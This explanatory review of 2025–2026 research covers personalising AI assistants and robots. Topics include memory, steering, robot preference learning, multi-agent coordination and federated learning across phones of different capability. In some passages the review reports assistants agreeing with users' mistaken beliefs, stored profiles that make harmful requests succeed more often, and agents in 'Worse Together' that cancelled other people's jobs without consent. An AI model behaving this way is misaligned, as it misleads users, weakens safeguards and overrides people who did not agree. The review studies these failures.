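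and adds α_k v_k to the model's activity whenever it writes a reply. The strength α_k grows when the user keeps complaining about the same thing and fades when the complaints stop, which lets the assistant follow a change in taste.

In simulation, training on the 1,000 people raised the share of moments at which the assistant correctly spoke or stayed silent from 14% to 82%. Most of the improvement came with the first 100 people. Steering raised the share to 87.5%, but that figure depends heavily on which language model plays the user, and was 40% and 55% with two other models.

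The researchers also asked 34 real people to read ten everyday scenes each and choose between a reply from the personalised assistant and one from an ordinary assistant. Participants chose the personalised reply 62% of the time, but it was tailored to a fictional person they knew nothing about. The result suggests that the training made the assistant's replies more considerate in general, but it is little evidence of whether the assistant could learn one participant's wishes.

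A second test addresses that question more directly. The same participants went through ten scenes and rated the assistant after each. Those whose assistant adapted to their ratings reported more trust, comfort and satisfaction than those whose assistant stayed the same. Each of the three conditions had about 11 people, so the researchers treat this result as a description of what happened rather than a firm estimate.

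### Agreeing too readily

An assistant that knows a user's opinions can please the user by repeating them. Researchers call this sycophancy, but agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs a qualification. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages, each suited to a fictional user, that invite a model to endorse a doubtful claim. They sent them to 14 models with and without information about that user.

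Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the increase. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate, while a long personal conversation raised it by about 2 points, even when it came from a different user.

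Training on human feedback seems to explain only part of why assistants agree too much. In three large collections of comparisons between answers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

Pulipaka and colleagues report far higher rates from notes. They tested 18 models on questions that called for an objective answer, with notes that included the user's beliefs. Those beliefs swayed the median model's answers on 97.8% of the questions. However, they had searched for combinations of notes and questions that cause failure, and they counted a question as failed if any of three answers was bad. The figure shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary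 users encounter it.

Leaving out irrelevant notes helps, but filtering can also remove useful ones. When the system kept only notes worded similarly enough to the question, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the share of questions on which the model failed to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97%. Using a second language model to select the notes lost less useful information but hardly reduced sycophancy.

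A better compromise was an automatically improved instruction for the model to sort notes by relevance and never treat the user's beliefs or opinions as fact. A vegetarian would still get vegetarian recipes, but the model wouldn't treat a user's faith in a particular diet as evidence that the diet cures disease.

What the notes record about a disagreement also affects the assistant's later answers. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), one memory system repeated users' mistaken moral views in 24.8% of cases when the assistant had originally been supportive, and in 15.7% when it had pushed back. In every system tested, sycophancy dropped sharply if the user had admitted the mistake. Recording "the user believed X, and the assistant explained why X is wrong" is therefore safer than recording "the user believes X".

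Memory also creates a new kind of false agreement, which *OP-Bench* (2026) includes in its tests. For example, a user mentions something they supposedly said last month, and the assistant confirms it even though its notes contain no record of it.

### Requests that a profile makes look harmless

A stored detail can make a dangerous request look innocent. If an assistant's notes describe a user as a chemistry teacher, it may assume that a question about a toxic gas is for a lesson. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared assistants with and without harmless memories on the same harmful requests. The memories raised the success rate of those requests by between 15.8% and 243.7%. These are relative increases, so a 243.7% increase would turn a 5% success rate into about 17%.

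Training on personal preferences can weaken safety as well. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already scored well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it for individual users. Fine-tuning on the two synthetic datasets lowered its scores on standard tests of those abilities by up to 20%, while fine-tuning on the real summaries left them about the same. An assistant trained with a weakened reward model could become less likely to refuse harmful requests, though it wouldn't necessarily be dangerous.

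A developer could guard against the first problem by checking each request for danger before adding the user's notes. That would stop a profile from excusing a harmful request, but the check would miss any warning sign in the notes, such as an earlier threat. For the second problem, the developer would need to repeat the safety tests after personalising the model, because better predictions of a user's preferences don't show whether the model has become less safe.

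### Stereotypes and privacy

Bayes' rule also shows how a profile can lead to stereotyping. Suppose only 10% of people in some age group like detailed answers, compared with 30% of all users. If the assistant starts from 10% and a member of that group chooses a detailed answer, its estimate that they like detail rises only to 31%. It takes a second such choice to reach 64%, about the same level a newcomer starting from 30% reaches after one. Starting from the group's percentage may improve the assistant's average accuracy and still be unfair to someone whose taste is unusual for their group.

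Simulated training data could contain such guesses. Xuan and colleagues asked five people to check a sample of their simulated preferences, and the raters found 92% at least acceptable. The raters judged, among other things, how well each preference suited the fictional person's profile. A stereotyped preference would score well on that question, so the check can't rule stereotypes out.

Pulipaka and colleagues found a related fault, in which a model applies the user's own traits to somebody else in a similar situation. This happened in 45% of the cases designed to provoke it. An assistant could reduce both problems by starting with the same estimate for everyone and relying on what each person chooses or says, though it would then need slightly more evidence from most people.

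A system that infers someone's preferences can also expose private facts about them. If three choices can show with 96% confidence that someone likes long answers, a few others might show that they are ill or in debt. Deleting the written notes doesn't remove this information if the system keeps a vector or weights learned from the same conversations.

An assistant can also use notes where they don't belong. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, which again used cases chosen to be difficult, notes about one part of a user's life distorted the median model's answers about another part in 53% of cases. The worst combination was notes about education in answers about health. The tests don't directly measure lost privacy, since users already know the facts about themselves. But someone who asks for help with a work email while a colleague is watching may not want the assistant to mention their divorce.

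Keeping personal data on the user's own device reduces the risk. Xuan and colleagues' assistant runs on a phone, stores running averages instead of past conversations, and was initially trained without real users' records. Running on a phone requires a smaller model, and theirs has 3 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. This approach also doesn't protect against another person who picks up the phone.

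### Limits on personalisation

In 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that personalisation should operate within bounds. Governments would set the outer limits on what any assistant may do, companies would add their own, and users could adapt the assistant within both. If B(x) is the set of permitted answers to prompt x, the assistant gives user u the answer

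y = the member of B(x) with the highest r_u(x, y).

The set of allowed answers, B(x), is the same for every user, so even a strong preference can't add a forbidden answer to it. If dangerous answers instead carried a fixed penalty, a strong enough preference could outweigh it.

The proposal works only if personalisation doesn't move the bounds. Dong and colleagues' results show that it may move them when one model learns both what a user likes and what is safe. The memory tests show that a profile can change which requests a model judges harmful. Both findings suggest enforcing the bounds with a separate system that doesn't see the user's profile or learn from the user's approval.

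People will also disagree about where to set the bounds. Narrow bounds would remove much of the benefit for people with minority views, whom pooled training already serves badly, but wide bounds would allow more harm.

Limits on what an assistant may say don't prevent sycophancy either, since no law or company policy forbids calling a poor business plan promising. Preventing it would take a limit on how the assistant uses what it knows about the user. Such a limit might let a user's profile affect an answer's tone, length and examples, but not its judgment of whether a claim is true.

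### When everyone has their own agent

Even an assistant that serves its own user well can leave a group worse off. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested agents (assistants that carry out tasks on their own) in four settings where several people share a limited resource. In each setting, they compared a team with one agent per person to a single coordinator that served everyone.

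| Setting and measure | Model | Team that can exchange messages | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Software release: value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, patient details spread over several calls: urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 85% |
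| Same | GPT-5.6-sol | 57% | 93% |

In the fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a booking, and one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

When teams shared a computing budget, many agents did nothing once the team grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent 4 to 7 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a better result for the group sometimes meant a worse one for a person who hadn't agreed to it.

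In the group orders, the main problem seems to have been timing. The special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent paid before reading it. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Claude Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% from simply running them again.

Separate agents don't necessarily do worse than a coordinator. In the clinic scenario, clearer instructions about urgent bookings raised the Claude Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%. A coordinator without those instructions succeeded 84% of the time. Every scenario involved a shortage that left room for compromise, so the results don't apply to tasks that people can do independently.

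These scores don't reflect the privacy risk of a coordinator that sees everyone's requests. That risk may be acceptable for a lunch order, but less so for patients' medical details or for people with competing interests. The rule about reading messages before paying exposes less information, since each agent sees only what the others send.

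## How do robots adapt to the people they work with?

Robots can adapt to people by collecting their rankings and comments, recording what people do for themselves, decoding their muscle signals, and practising with many kinds of partner. Each approach has had some success, mostly in small tests. But a robot closely fitted to one person's taste or rooms can do worse with other people or in other rooms.

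A preference about where a pan belongs affects only the score of a run, R_u. Someone who works beside the robot also affects what happens during the run. Suppose Ben's robot hands him a mug. Ben's hand moves while the arm is moving, and his posture and voice carry information about what he wants. After two slow handovers, he may start to lean forward and grab the mug early. If b is Ben's action, the next state follows

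P_d(s′ | s, a, b),

and b depends on what the robot has done so far. A new policy can therefore change Ben's behaviour, and recordings made with the old policy may no longer predict it.

### Learning how someone wants a task done

Ben may recognise a good handover without being able to describe one. In *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), people teach a robot by ranking three motions at a time. The system represents each motion ξ as a short list of numbers, Φ(ξ), and models the user's reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, ω·Φ(ξ). After each ranking, it updates its estimate of the weights ω with Bayes' rule.

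Choosing which three motions to show is difficult. One standard method, information gain, picks motions that differ from each other but have equal scores under the current estimate, because ranking them reveals the most about ω. Suppose the two numbers are speed and height, each from −1 to 1, and the robot has correctly estimated that Ben cares only about speed. The method then shows him motions with a speed of 0 and different heights, which all score 0, although the fastest motion would score 1. Even as the estimate improves, the robot keeps showing Ben mediocre handovers, so he sees no progress.

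Another method, CMA-ES, samples new motions near the ones the user ranked highly. The motions improve but become more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two motions differ by only 0.1 in reward, the user has about a 52% chance of ranking them correctly.

Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidate motions from the same promising region, sorts them into three clusters and shows the centre of each. The motions it shows are fairly good and easy to tell apart.

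Fourteen university students tried all three methods. They taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and they taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to express happiness, sadness or anger. Each handover lasted 9 seconds, so each ranking required at least 27 seconds of watching.

| Method | Robot seemed to adapt (0–8) | Easy to use (0–8) | Preference (0 = last, 2 = first) |
|---|---|---|---|
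| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

The students liked information gain least, but it was the most accurate method in simulations that described each motion with four or eight numbers. The real tasks used four and six. CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32 numbers. So although the students' ratings show that visible progress matters to people, CMA-ES-IG may not have learned their tastes best. CMA-ES-IG also needs a stock of varied motions to choose from, in this case 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures.

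Watching and comparing motions is much more tiring for some people than for students. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a wheeled robot fetching items for a meal, then expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each person tried three ways of doing this:

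| Method | Average time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Completed |
| Comparing pairs of settings | 30 min (limit) | About 41 of 153 comparisons |
| Speaking or typing freely | 6 min 16 s | Completed, with 4 to 226 words |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Free comments were less demanding than comparisons on every measure of workload. They also required less mental and physical effort than the questionnaire, although they took two minutes longer.

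A language model turned the comments into rules. It first sorted each comment using a framework from occupational therapy, which separates, for example, muscle weakness from a need to feel safe. It then wrote a decision tree for each setting. If someone felt unsafe when the robot came up on their left, the rule might be for the robot to keep a medium distance by default and a larger one when approaching from the side. The system generated ten versions of the rules, and a second language model chose the one with the fewest structural errors. Two experts checked all 42 inferred preferences and found that the trees represented every one correctly.

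Participants were largely satisfied with their rules, and three occupational therapists considered the rules safe. But no robot has yet acted on them, and Shankar and colleagues didn't compare them with rules based on the questionnaire. The workload comparison also somewhat overstates the effort of ranking, because the test required every possible pair. A method that selects which pairs to present, as CMA-ES-IG does, would need fewer. Shankar and colleagues argue that even those methods are too demanding for people with severe impairments. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

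Both methods start from nothing with each new user. Ratings from other people could give the robot a better starting point. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) used 9,238 judgements from 444 people about whether a robot's action was appropriate in a simulated living room. One person may welcome a robot serving food at a party, while another considers it unsafe near a child or a dog. The method learns a vector for each person, as some text assistants do, and combines it with a description of the scene. This improved predictions with several kinds of model, even when each person had rated only a few scenes.

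### Making sense of a vague request

People often don't say exactly what they want because they expect a helper to know. In *PARAssist*, Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) tried to interpret requests such as "help me with the laundry" by comparing the tasks a person does alone with the ones they ask the robot to do.

A vision-language model watches the person and rates each task on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down or lifting. A small statistical model then learns which demands make this person ask for help. When a vague request comes, the system lists possible tasks and gives each one the score

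relevance to the situation × probability that this person wants help with it.

Suppose pouring in detergent has a relevance of 0.9, but Ben usually does such things himself, so the probability that he wants help is 0.3. Taking a shirt down from the top of the dryer has a relevance of 0.7, and because Ben often asks for help with high shelves, the probability is 0.9. Multiplying relevance by probability gives 0.27 for the detergent and 0.63 for the shirt, so taking down the shirt ranks higher.

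The team ran ten trials for each of three patterns, in which the user had asked for help with high reaching, bending or heavy lifting. At least one of the system's top two suggestions both matched the pattern and helped to start the washing machine in 9 of the reaching trials and in all of the bending and lifting trials. Without the personal model, neither suggestion matched the pattern in 7 of the reaching trials and 6 of the lifting trials.

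The user doesn't have to rank or explain anything, but generating the suggestions took 56 to 76 seconds on average. A faster setting took 20 to 24 seconds and succeeded in 8, 10 and 7 trials. The system also has to watch the person at home and keep a record of their activities.

No outside users took part. The system received the same videos in each of the ten trials, so the results measure its consistency on one set of behaviour, not how well it works for different people. In a second demonstration, members of the research group played a university receptionist and the people at the desk. Aliasghari and Nejat did not study whether the suggestions match what users want, leaving that to future work.

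### Preferences that are hard to satisfy

A robot can accurately model what someone wants and still fail to learn to do it. Kim and Choi (2026) argue in *To Go Far, Go Together* that this failure could create a new group of badly served users.

Suppose a robot trots at 1 metre per second, and one user's ideal speed is 2 m/s while another's is 5 m/s. Each user's score for a speed v is exp(−(v − ideal)²), which ranks every pair of speeds in the order that user prefers. If the robot speeds up to 1.1 m/s, the first user's score rises from 0.37 to 0.44. The second user's score stays below one in a million, so training gets almost no signal that faster is better.

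A policy trained for one user can be a starting point for training another user's policy. If the first user's policy runs at 2 m/s, that is close enough to start training for someone who prefers 3 m/s, and so on up to 5 m/s. Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, saves every policy it trains. At each stage, it scores each user's best saved policy under that user's own reward model. It ignores users whose score is below a minimum, because training for them would provide too little signal. From the rest, it picks the user with the lowest score and continues training from that user's best policy. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that scores highest under their reward model.

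In simulations with 12 scripted users and two types of robot, average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best competing method. Training took 1.1 hours, compared with 2.6 hours for the fastest competitor. Much of the improvement was among users whom ordinary training had served badly. Grouping users into clusters with representative rewards, as PREC does, doesn't remove this problem, because a cluster's reward can also be hard to optimise.

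Kim and Choi's scripted users differed only in their preferred speed and, in some tests, energy use or height, so a chain of similar users is easy to find. A real person with an unusual preference might not resemble any other user, and would then still be hard to serve.

### A robot fitted to one room

A person's home also shapes what they need from a robot. *Splat2Act* (Ye, Jaganathan and colleagues, 2026) personalises a robot to a particular home and its owner's belongings without anyone demonstrating a task. The owner spends 20 to 30 minutes scanning the rooms with a phone, then supplies a photograph and the dimensions of each object.

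Software builds a realistic virtual copy of the rooms and finds surfaces where objects could stand. A scripted program then uses every object's exact position to pick up objects in the copy, and records the successful attempts. Ye and colleagues used these recordings to fine-tune π0.5 in two stages, first on a wide range of public objects and then on the owner's objects.

Before fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in none of the trials, since it had never controlled this type of robot. The best personalised policy picked up objects in 62.5% of simulated trials in the office it was trained for. On a real robot in that office it succeeded 63.9% of the time, but in a laboratory it had not seen, its success rate fell by half or more:

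| First stage of training | Real office | Lab, black table | Lab, yellow table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same office | 23 of 36 | 6 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| 101 scanned places | 21 of 36 | 4 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

The objects were the same in the laboratory, so familiarity with the owner's belongings was not enough. Ye and colleagues suggest that training a policy on many places first makes it less brittle. In the laboratory, the two policies succeeded almost equally often, 10 and 9 times out of 36, which doesn't support this. A simulated test gives better support. When the two office policies were tested in a conference room, the one first trained on 101 places succeeded in 37.1% of trials and the other in 17.1%.

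Personalising a robot's policy to one place can make it perform worse in another. A policy with only the first stage of office training succeeded in 40% of simulated office trials, but in just 15% after further training for the conference room. An owner who moves house may therefore need to go back to the earlier policy before scanning the new rooms.

### Reading a new person's muscles

Some systems need to recognise a person's movements before they can respond to them. When someone pinches two fingers together, muscles in the forearm produce small electrical signals that electrodes on the skin can pick up. The signals vary with the person's anatomy and the exact position of the electrodes, so older systems typically needed a calibration session for each user.

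*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a wristband from Meta that works for new users without calibration. It has 48 electrodes and, according to heise online's *Meta turns the wrist into a computer interface*, recognises pinches, taps and swipes in the air. Wrist movements steer a cursor, and the user can write by tracing letters on a table or a leg with one finger.

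Meta trained its handwriting model on recordings from thousands of people, according to *Demo*, its conference summary. New users wrote with it at 20.9 words per minute. Adapting the model to an individual improved its performance by a further 16%, so most of its ability came from other people's data. The tests involved controlling a computer, but the same gestures could direct a robot.

Pooling people's data works better for recognising gestures than for learning preferences because a pinch has the same correct label for everyone. Ben's and Cara's muscle signals may differ, but more recordings help the model find what the signals have in common.

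This advantage shrinks when a person can no longer make the standard movement. *MyoGestic* (2025) describes a 32-channel bracelet for people who have lost hand function after damage to the nervous system. They often struggle even to imagine the movement, so the system adapts to each participant. A screen shows one hand making the movement to copy and another making the movement the system has decoded. The participant can compare the two and adjust the next attempt, so the person and the decoder adapt to each other. Meta has released over 100 hours of recordings from 300 people. Scimex's *Could you swap your mouse and keyboard for a smart bracelet?* lists muscle weakness, finger amputation and paralysis among the conditions that future research could address.

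### Working with an unfamiliar partner

A common way to train cooperating agents is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play has worked very well in competitive games such as Go, but it often produces poor teammates.

Suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor. They pass cleanly if both keep right or both keep left. If the robot keeps right with probability p and its partner with probability q, they pass cleanly with probability

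pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

In self-play the partner is a copy of the robot, so q = p, and the formula becomes p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% when p is one half and 100% when p is 0 or 1. Training therefore pushes the robot towards always keeping right or always keeping left. Both habits score perfectly in training, so the robot can't learn from its score which one people use. If the robot always keeps right and meets a person who always keeps left, they block each other every time.

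*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) traces the problem to the assumption that a partner will be optimal or similar to the agent itself. People are neither, since they hesitate, take detours and change their minds. This can leave a self-play agent in situations it never met in training. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) calls the agents' resulting behaviour rigid.

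The usual remedy is to train with a more varied set of partners. One well-known method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains a new agent alongside saved copies of self-play agents from different points in their training, so it practises with both clumsy and skilled partners. Varying the training environment can also help. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) cites evidence that a single self-play agent cooperates better with unfamiliar partners after training in many computer-generated environments. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create virtual versions of a task in which certain states are off limits. If the shortest route is blocked, for example, an agent has to work with a partner who takes a longer one. They report that the method also works well with human partners.

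An agent can also try to identify its partner's strategy during the task. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested such an agent, TALENTS, with 119 people recruited online. Each person played three four-minute rounds of a cooperative game, with a different agent each time. The researchers slowed the agents down to human speed so that they couldn't gain an advantage by reacting faster.

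Teams scored higher with TALENTS than with either of the other agents. Participants also found TALENTS more fluent and trustworthy than an agent trained simply to respond well to a population of partners, but the study reports no such advantage over GAMMA, the other agent. After exclusions, the score comparison seems to include about 86 people. Four minutes is long enough to test first impressions, but too short to test whether a person and an agent develop better habits together over weeks.

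A team can also score highly when the agent does nearly all the work and the person gets in the way. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) therefore analyses how much the players depend on each other's actions. In its user study, people played 16 rounds of a cooking game, each with a different artificial partner.

### How people react to the same robot

Two people who do the same task with the same robot may disagree about whether it helped. In *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits*, Bo, Hriscu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 volunteers to play a nurse collecting food, drinks and medicines for a patient. Each person worked once with an insistent robot and once with a reserved one. The insistent robot followed people, kept offering help and asked them to face it when they spoke. The reserved robot came over only when someone asked or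 when the task seemed to require it.

Average engagement was almost the same, at 3.64 for the insistent robot and 3.57 for the reserved one. Fourteen people preferred the insistent robot, 15 preferred the reserved one and 3 were undecided. Yet participants rated the insistent robot about one point more intrusive on a five-point scale, so some must have accepted the intrusion in return for its constant attention.

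People with higher scores for neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and stress, found the robots more intrusive overall, but no personality trait significantly predicted which robot someone would prefer. Men were more likely than women to choose the insistent robot, though the estimate is so imprecise that the difference could be anything from slight to huge. The study also tested many combinations of traits and outcomes in a small group, so some of its weaker findings may be due to chance. A robot that set its behaviour using a personality test or a person's gender would often get it wrong. It would be more reliable to let people briefly try each style and then ask which they prefer.

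The robot's style also affected how much people's personalities showed in their behaviour. With the reserved robot, outgoing people had shorter interactions and conscientious people had longer ones. Neither pattern was significant with the insistent robot, which left people less room to act in their own way. A robot that intervenes constantly may therefore collect poorer evidence about the person it is adapting to.

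### When help becomes dependence

A physical robot can make personalisation more effective than a screen can. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people learned more from a personalised tutor when it was a robot in the room than when it was on a screen or only a voice. In some healthcare studies, people trusted robots more than tablets and followed the robots' instructions more readily. Other studies found no difference in trust between a robot and a virtual character or a smart speaker.

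The same influence can do harm. Andriella and colleagues identify five main risks: loss of autonomy, biased models of the user, manipulation, dehumanisation and loss of privacy. Their analysis draws on earlier research and workshop debates among experts, so it is more useful for understanding how harm could arise than for estimating how often it does. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of robots dehumanising people in this way.

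A robot that helps slightly too much can reduce its owner's autonomy. If it always fetches things from high shelves, its owner may stop reaching for them and gradually lose the strength or confidence to do so. The robot's records would still look excellent, because the owner would make more requests and the robot would complete them. Andriella and colleagues cite an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal.

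PARAssist shows how a system could reinforce a person's reliance on help. It learns from the tasks people did alone or handed over in the past seven days only. As someone hands over more, the recent record contains fewer examples of them managing by themselves, and the system becomes more likely to offer help. That would suit a person with a lasting injury but could slow the recovery of someone who needs the exercise, and the record of requests can look the same for both.

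A biased model can sustain itself in a similar way. If a teaching robot underestimates a child and sets only easy exercises, the child never gets a chance to show that they can do harder ones. Andriella and colleagues expect such effects to be easier to reverse after a brief encounter than after months of use, though a bad first impression can still put someone off a robot permanently.

Letting users choose the settings keeps them in control, but it takes time and effort that some people can't spare. Shankar and colleagues' approach is a reasonable compromise for simple settings. The user talks for a few minutes, the system writes the rules, and the user can read them and object before the robot follows them. Written rules are much easier to check than a vector of learned weights.

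People can become dependent on a robot even if they can read its rules, because they may approve of help that weakens them. To detect this, carers would need to check from time to time what the person can still do without the robot. Andriella and colleagues add that withdrawing a robot can cause a sudden loss of ability or confidence, so its owner may need help to become independent again before it is taken away.

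## What happens when users and devices differ together?

When different groups of users tend to have different devices, a decision about hardware can affect some groups more than others. For example, if a developer leaves slow phones out of training to save time, the model learns less about what their owners want.

Which device someone uses depends partly on who they are and where they live. Income affects what people can buy, but someone may also keep an old phone because its menus are familiar, choose one for its screen reader, or live in a country where shops don't sell the newest models. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (Zanella, Delgado de Santos et al., 2026) studied 53,253 phones on one network in a European capital over two weeks. The study sorted the 178 phone models into three tiers by age, price and speed. A typical low-tier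 phone was more than four years old and cost about a sixth as much as a typical high-tier one.

Owners of better phones travelled more widely and less predictably. Across phone models, the rank correlation between capability and how far owners typically travelled was 0.77. That figure compares averages for whole models, and much less can be inferred about one person from their phone. Low-tier phones were only slightly more common in deprived neighbourhoods. At any cutoff on the city's deprivation ranking, the share of people below it differs by at most 5 percentage points between tiers.

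The mix of phones also varies by place. Low-tier phones made up 22% of the sample in the capital, but 41% in a similar nationwide grouping from 2022. A developer who tests only in the capital would therefore include too few low-tier phones.

### Is it the phone or the person?

Suppose the developer of an assistant finds that everyone with a cheap phone chooses short answers and everyone with a costly phone chooses long ones. The data fill only two of the four cells in this table:

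| | People who own cheap phones | People who own costly phones |
|---|---|---|
| Using a cheap phone | 50 words | No data |
| Using a costly phone | No data | 200 words |

Let b be the number of words that an expensive phone adds to the preferred length, and c the number added by being the kind of person who buys one. From the data, we know that b + c = 150, but b = 150 and c = 0 fits just as well as b = 0 and c = 150. If someone from the first column gets an expensive phone, their preferred length could be anywhere from 50 to 200 words, and data from a million more people in the same two cells would not narrow that range.

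Someone who chooses short answers on a slow phone may like them, or may want to avoid a long wait. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran the same small language model on four Android phones. It wrote 72 tokens a second on a OnePlus 15, a current flagship, and 1.7 on a Redmi 9A, a budget phone. At those speeds, a 200-word answer takes about 4 seconds on the OnePlus and more than two and a half minutes on the Redmi.

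To find out, the developer needs data from the empty cells. In the kitchen example, Ana filled one of them when she scored Ben's robot. The developer could lend expensive phones to randomly chosen owners of cheap ones and see whether they still choose 50 words. Watching people who upgrade on their own is easier but less reliable, because they may also have a new job or a higher income. The other empty cell matters too, since a slow phone may frustrate people who like detail more than others.

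### How federated learning can lose the owners of slow phones

Federated learning trains one model on many devices while each person's data stays on their own device. In each round, a server sends the current model to a selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its owner's data and sends back the changed model, without the data. The server then combines the copies:

w = Σ (n_k/n) w_k,

where w_k is the model from phone k, n_k is the number of examples on that phone and n is the total. The result is the starting point for the next round.

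Suppose the model is a single number. Of 100 people, 70 have fast phones and want the value 0, and 30 have slow phones and want 10. If everyone has the same amount of data and each phone learns its owner's value, the average is

(70 × 0 + 30 × 10)/100 = 3.

The model is then wrong by 3 for owners of fast phones and by 7 for owners of slow ones.

Without a deadline, a round can't finish until the last phone reports, so the server often sets one. If all the slow phones miss the deadline, the model learns 0, and the error for their owners rises from 7 to 10. But the average error over all 100 people falls from 4.2 to 3, so a developer who checks only that figure would think the deadline had improved the model.

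Weighting by the amount of data can have a similar effect without any deadline. In Zanella and colleagues' data, a high-tier phone recorded 155 points per trajectory on average, compared with 99 for a low-tier phone. With that ratio, the model in the example would learn 2.1 instead of 3.

### Evidence from real users

Maeng, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning*, gave the first evidence of this problem from a real system. Earlier simulations had assigned devices to users at random, which removes any link between the two. The researchers, who worked at Meta, examined a recommender system with billions of users and found that some user characteristics were common on low-end devices and rare on others. They then trained a model without the low-end devices, following a rule from Google's keyboard app, which had barred phones with less than 2 GB of memory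 from training. Owners of low-end devices lost 17.6 times as much accuracy as the average user. (This is a ratio, so the loss itself may have been small.)

Maeng and colleagues used data on advert clicks to simulate a strong link between device and taste. Excluding low-end devices reduced overall accuracy by only 1.26%, but the change in accuracy differed by 22.4 percentage points between the best- and worst-affected tiers. The effects were about a tenth as large with film ratings. The researchers suggest that people agree more about which films are good than about which adverts are worth a click.

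Zanella and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 when they trained a model to predict where a phone's owner would go next. When they left out low-tier phones, the average error stayed at about 737 metres, but the phone's tier explained 16% more of the variation in errors. With equal numbers of phones from each tier, tier explained 34% less of the variation, and the average error was 731 metres.

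This measure doesn't show which tier gets the worse predictions. Owners of cheap phones travelled less, which may make them easier to predict, so balancing could even mainly benefit owners of expensive phones. The training also ran on servers that held data from groups of phones, not on the phones themselves.

### Letting weak phones train less

A weak phone can take part by training a smaller version of the model, for example with a quarter of the units in each layer. The server averages each unit over the phones that trained it. But some units are then trained only on fast phones, and so only on data from the people who own them. In Maeng and colleagues' advert simulation, this method produced a gap of 8.1 percentage points between device tiers when users' tastes were linked to their devices, and almost none when they weren't.

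Another way to reduce the load on weak phones is to have them train the whole model but send their changes in fewer bits. The best version of this method left a gap of only 1.4 points. It mainly hurt owners of better phones, because rounding errors from the weak phones entered the shared model. *Heterogeneous federated collaborative filtering using FAIR* (2023) compresses a recommender's large tables to fit each device's memory, so that every device can take part.

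For language models, developers often train a small adapter and leave the original model unchanged. The standard method, LoRA, adds a product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix W:

W + BA.

For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the adapter's rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, full training changes 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter changes 131,072 at rank 16 and 8,192 at rank 1. A strong phone might therefore train an adapter of rank 16, and a weak phone one of rank 1.

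An early method for combining such adapters, HETLoRA, gives a weak phone only the first few ranks. As *Fed-HeLLo* (2025) points out, this leaves fewer devices, those with more memory, to train the higher ranks. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Hu and Xu, 2026) instead divides the adapter into separate rank-1 pieces. In each round, a phone trains a random selection of pieces and uses the others without changing them, so weak phones contribute to every piece over time.

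On a test of following instructions, this method scored 65.0, compared with 58.1 for HETLoRA and 66.9 when every device could train the full rank. When each device had data from different tasks, the scores were closer, at 60.8, 58.8 and 61.3 respectively. However, a weak phone has to download the whole adapter every round, even if it trains only one piece. The scores also measure the shared model as a whole, not how well it serves owners of weak phones.

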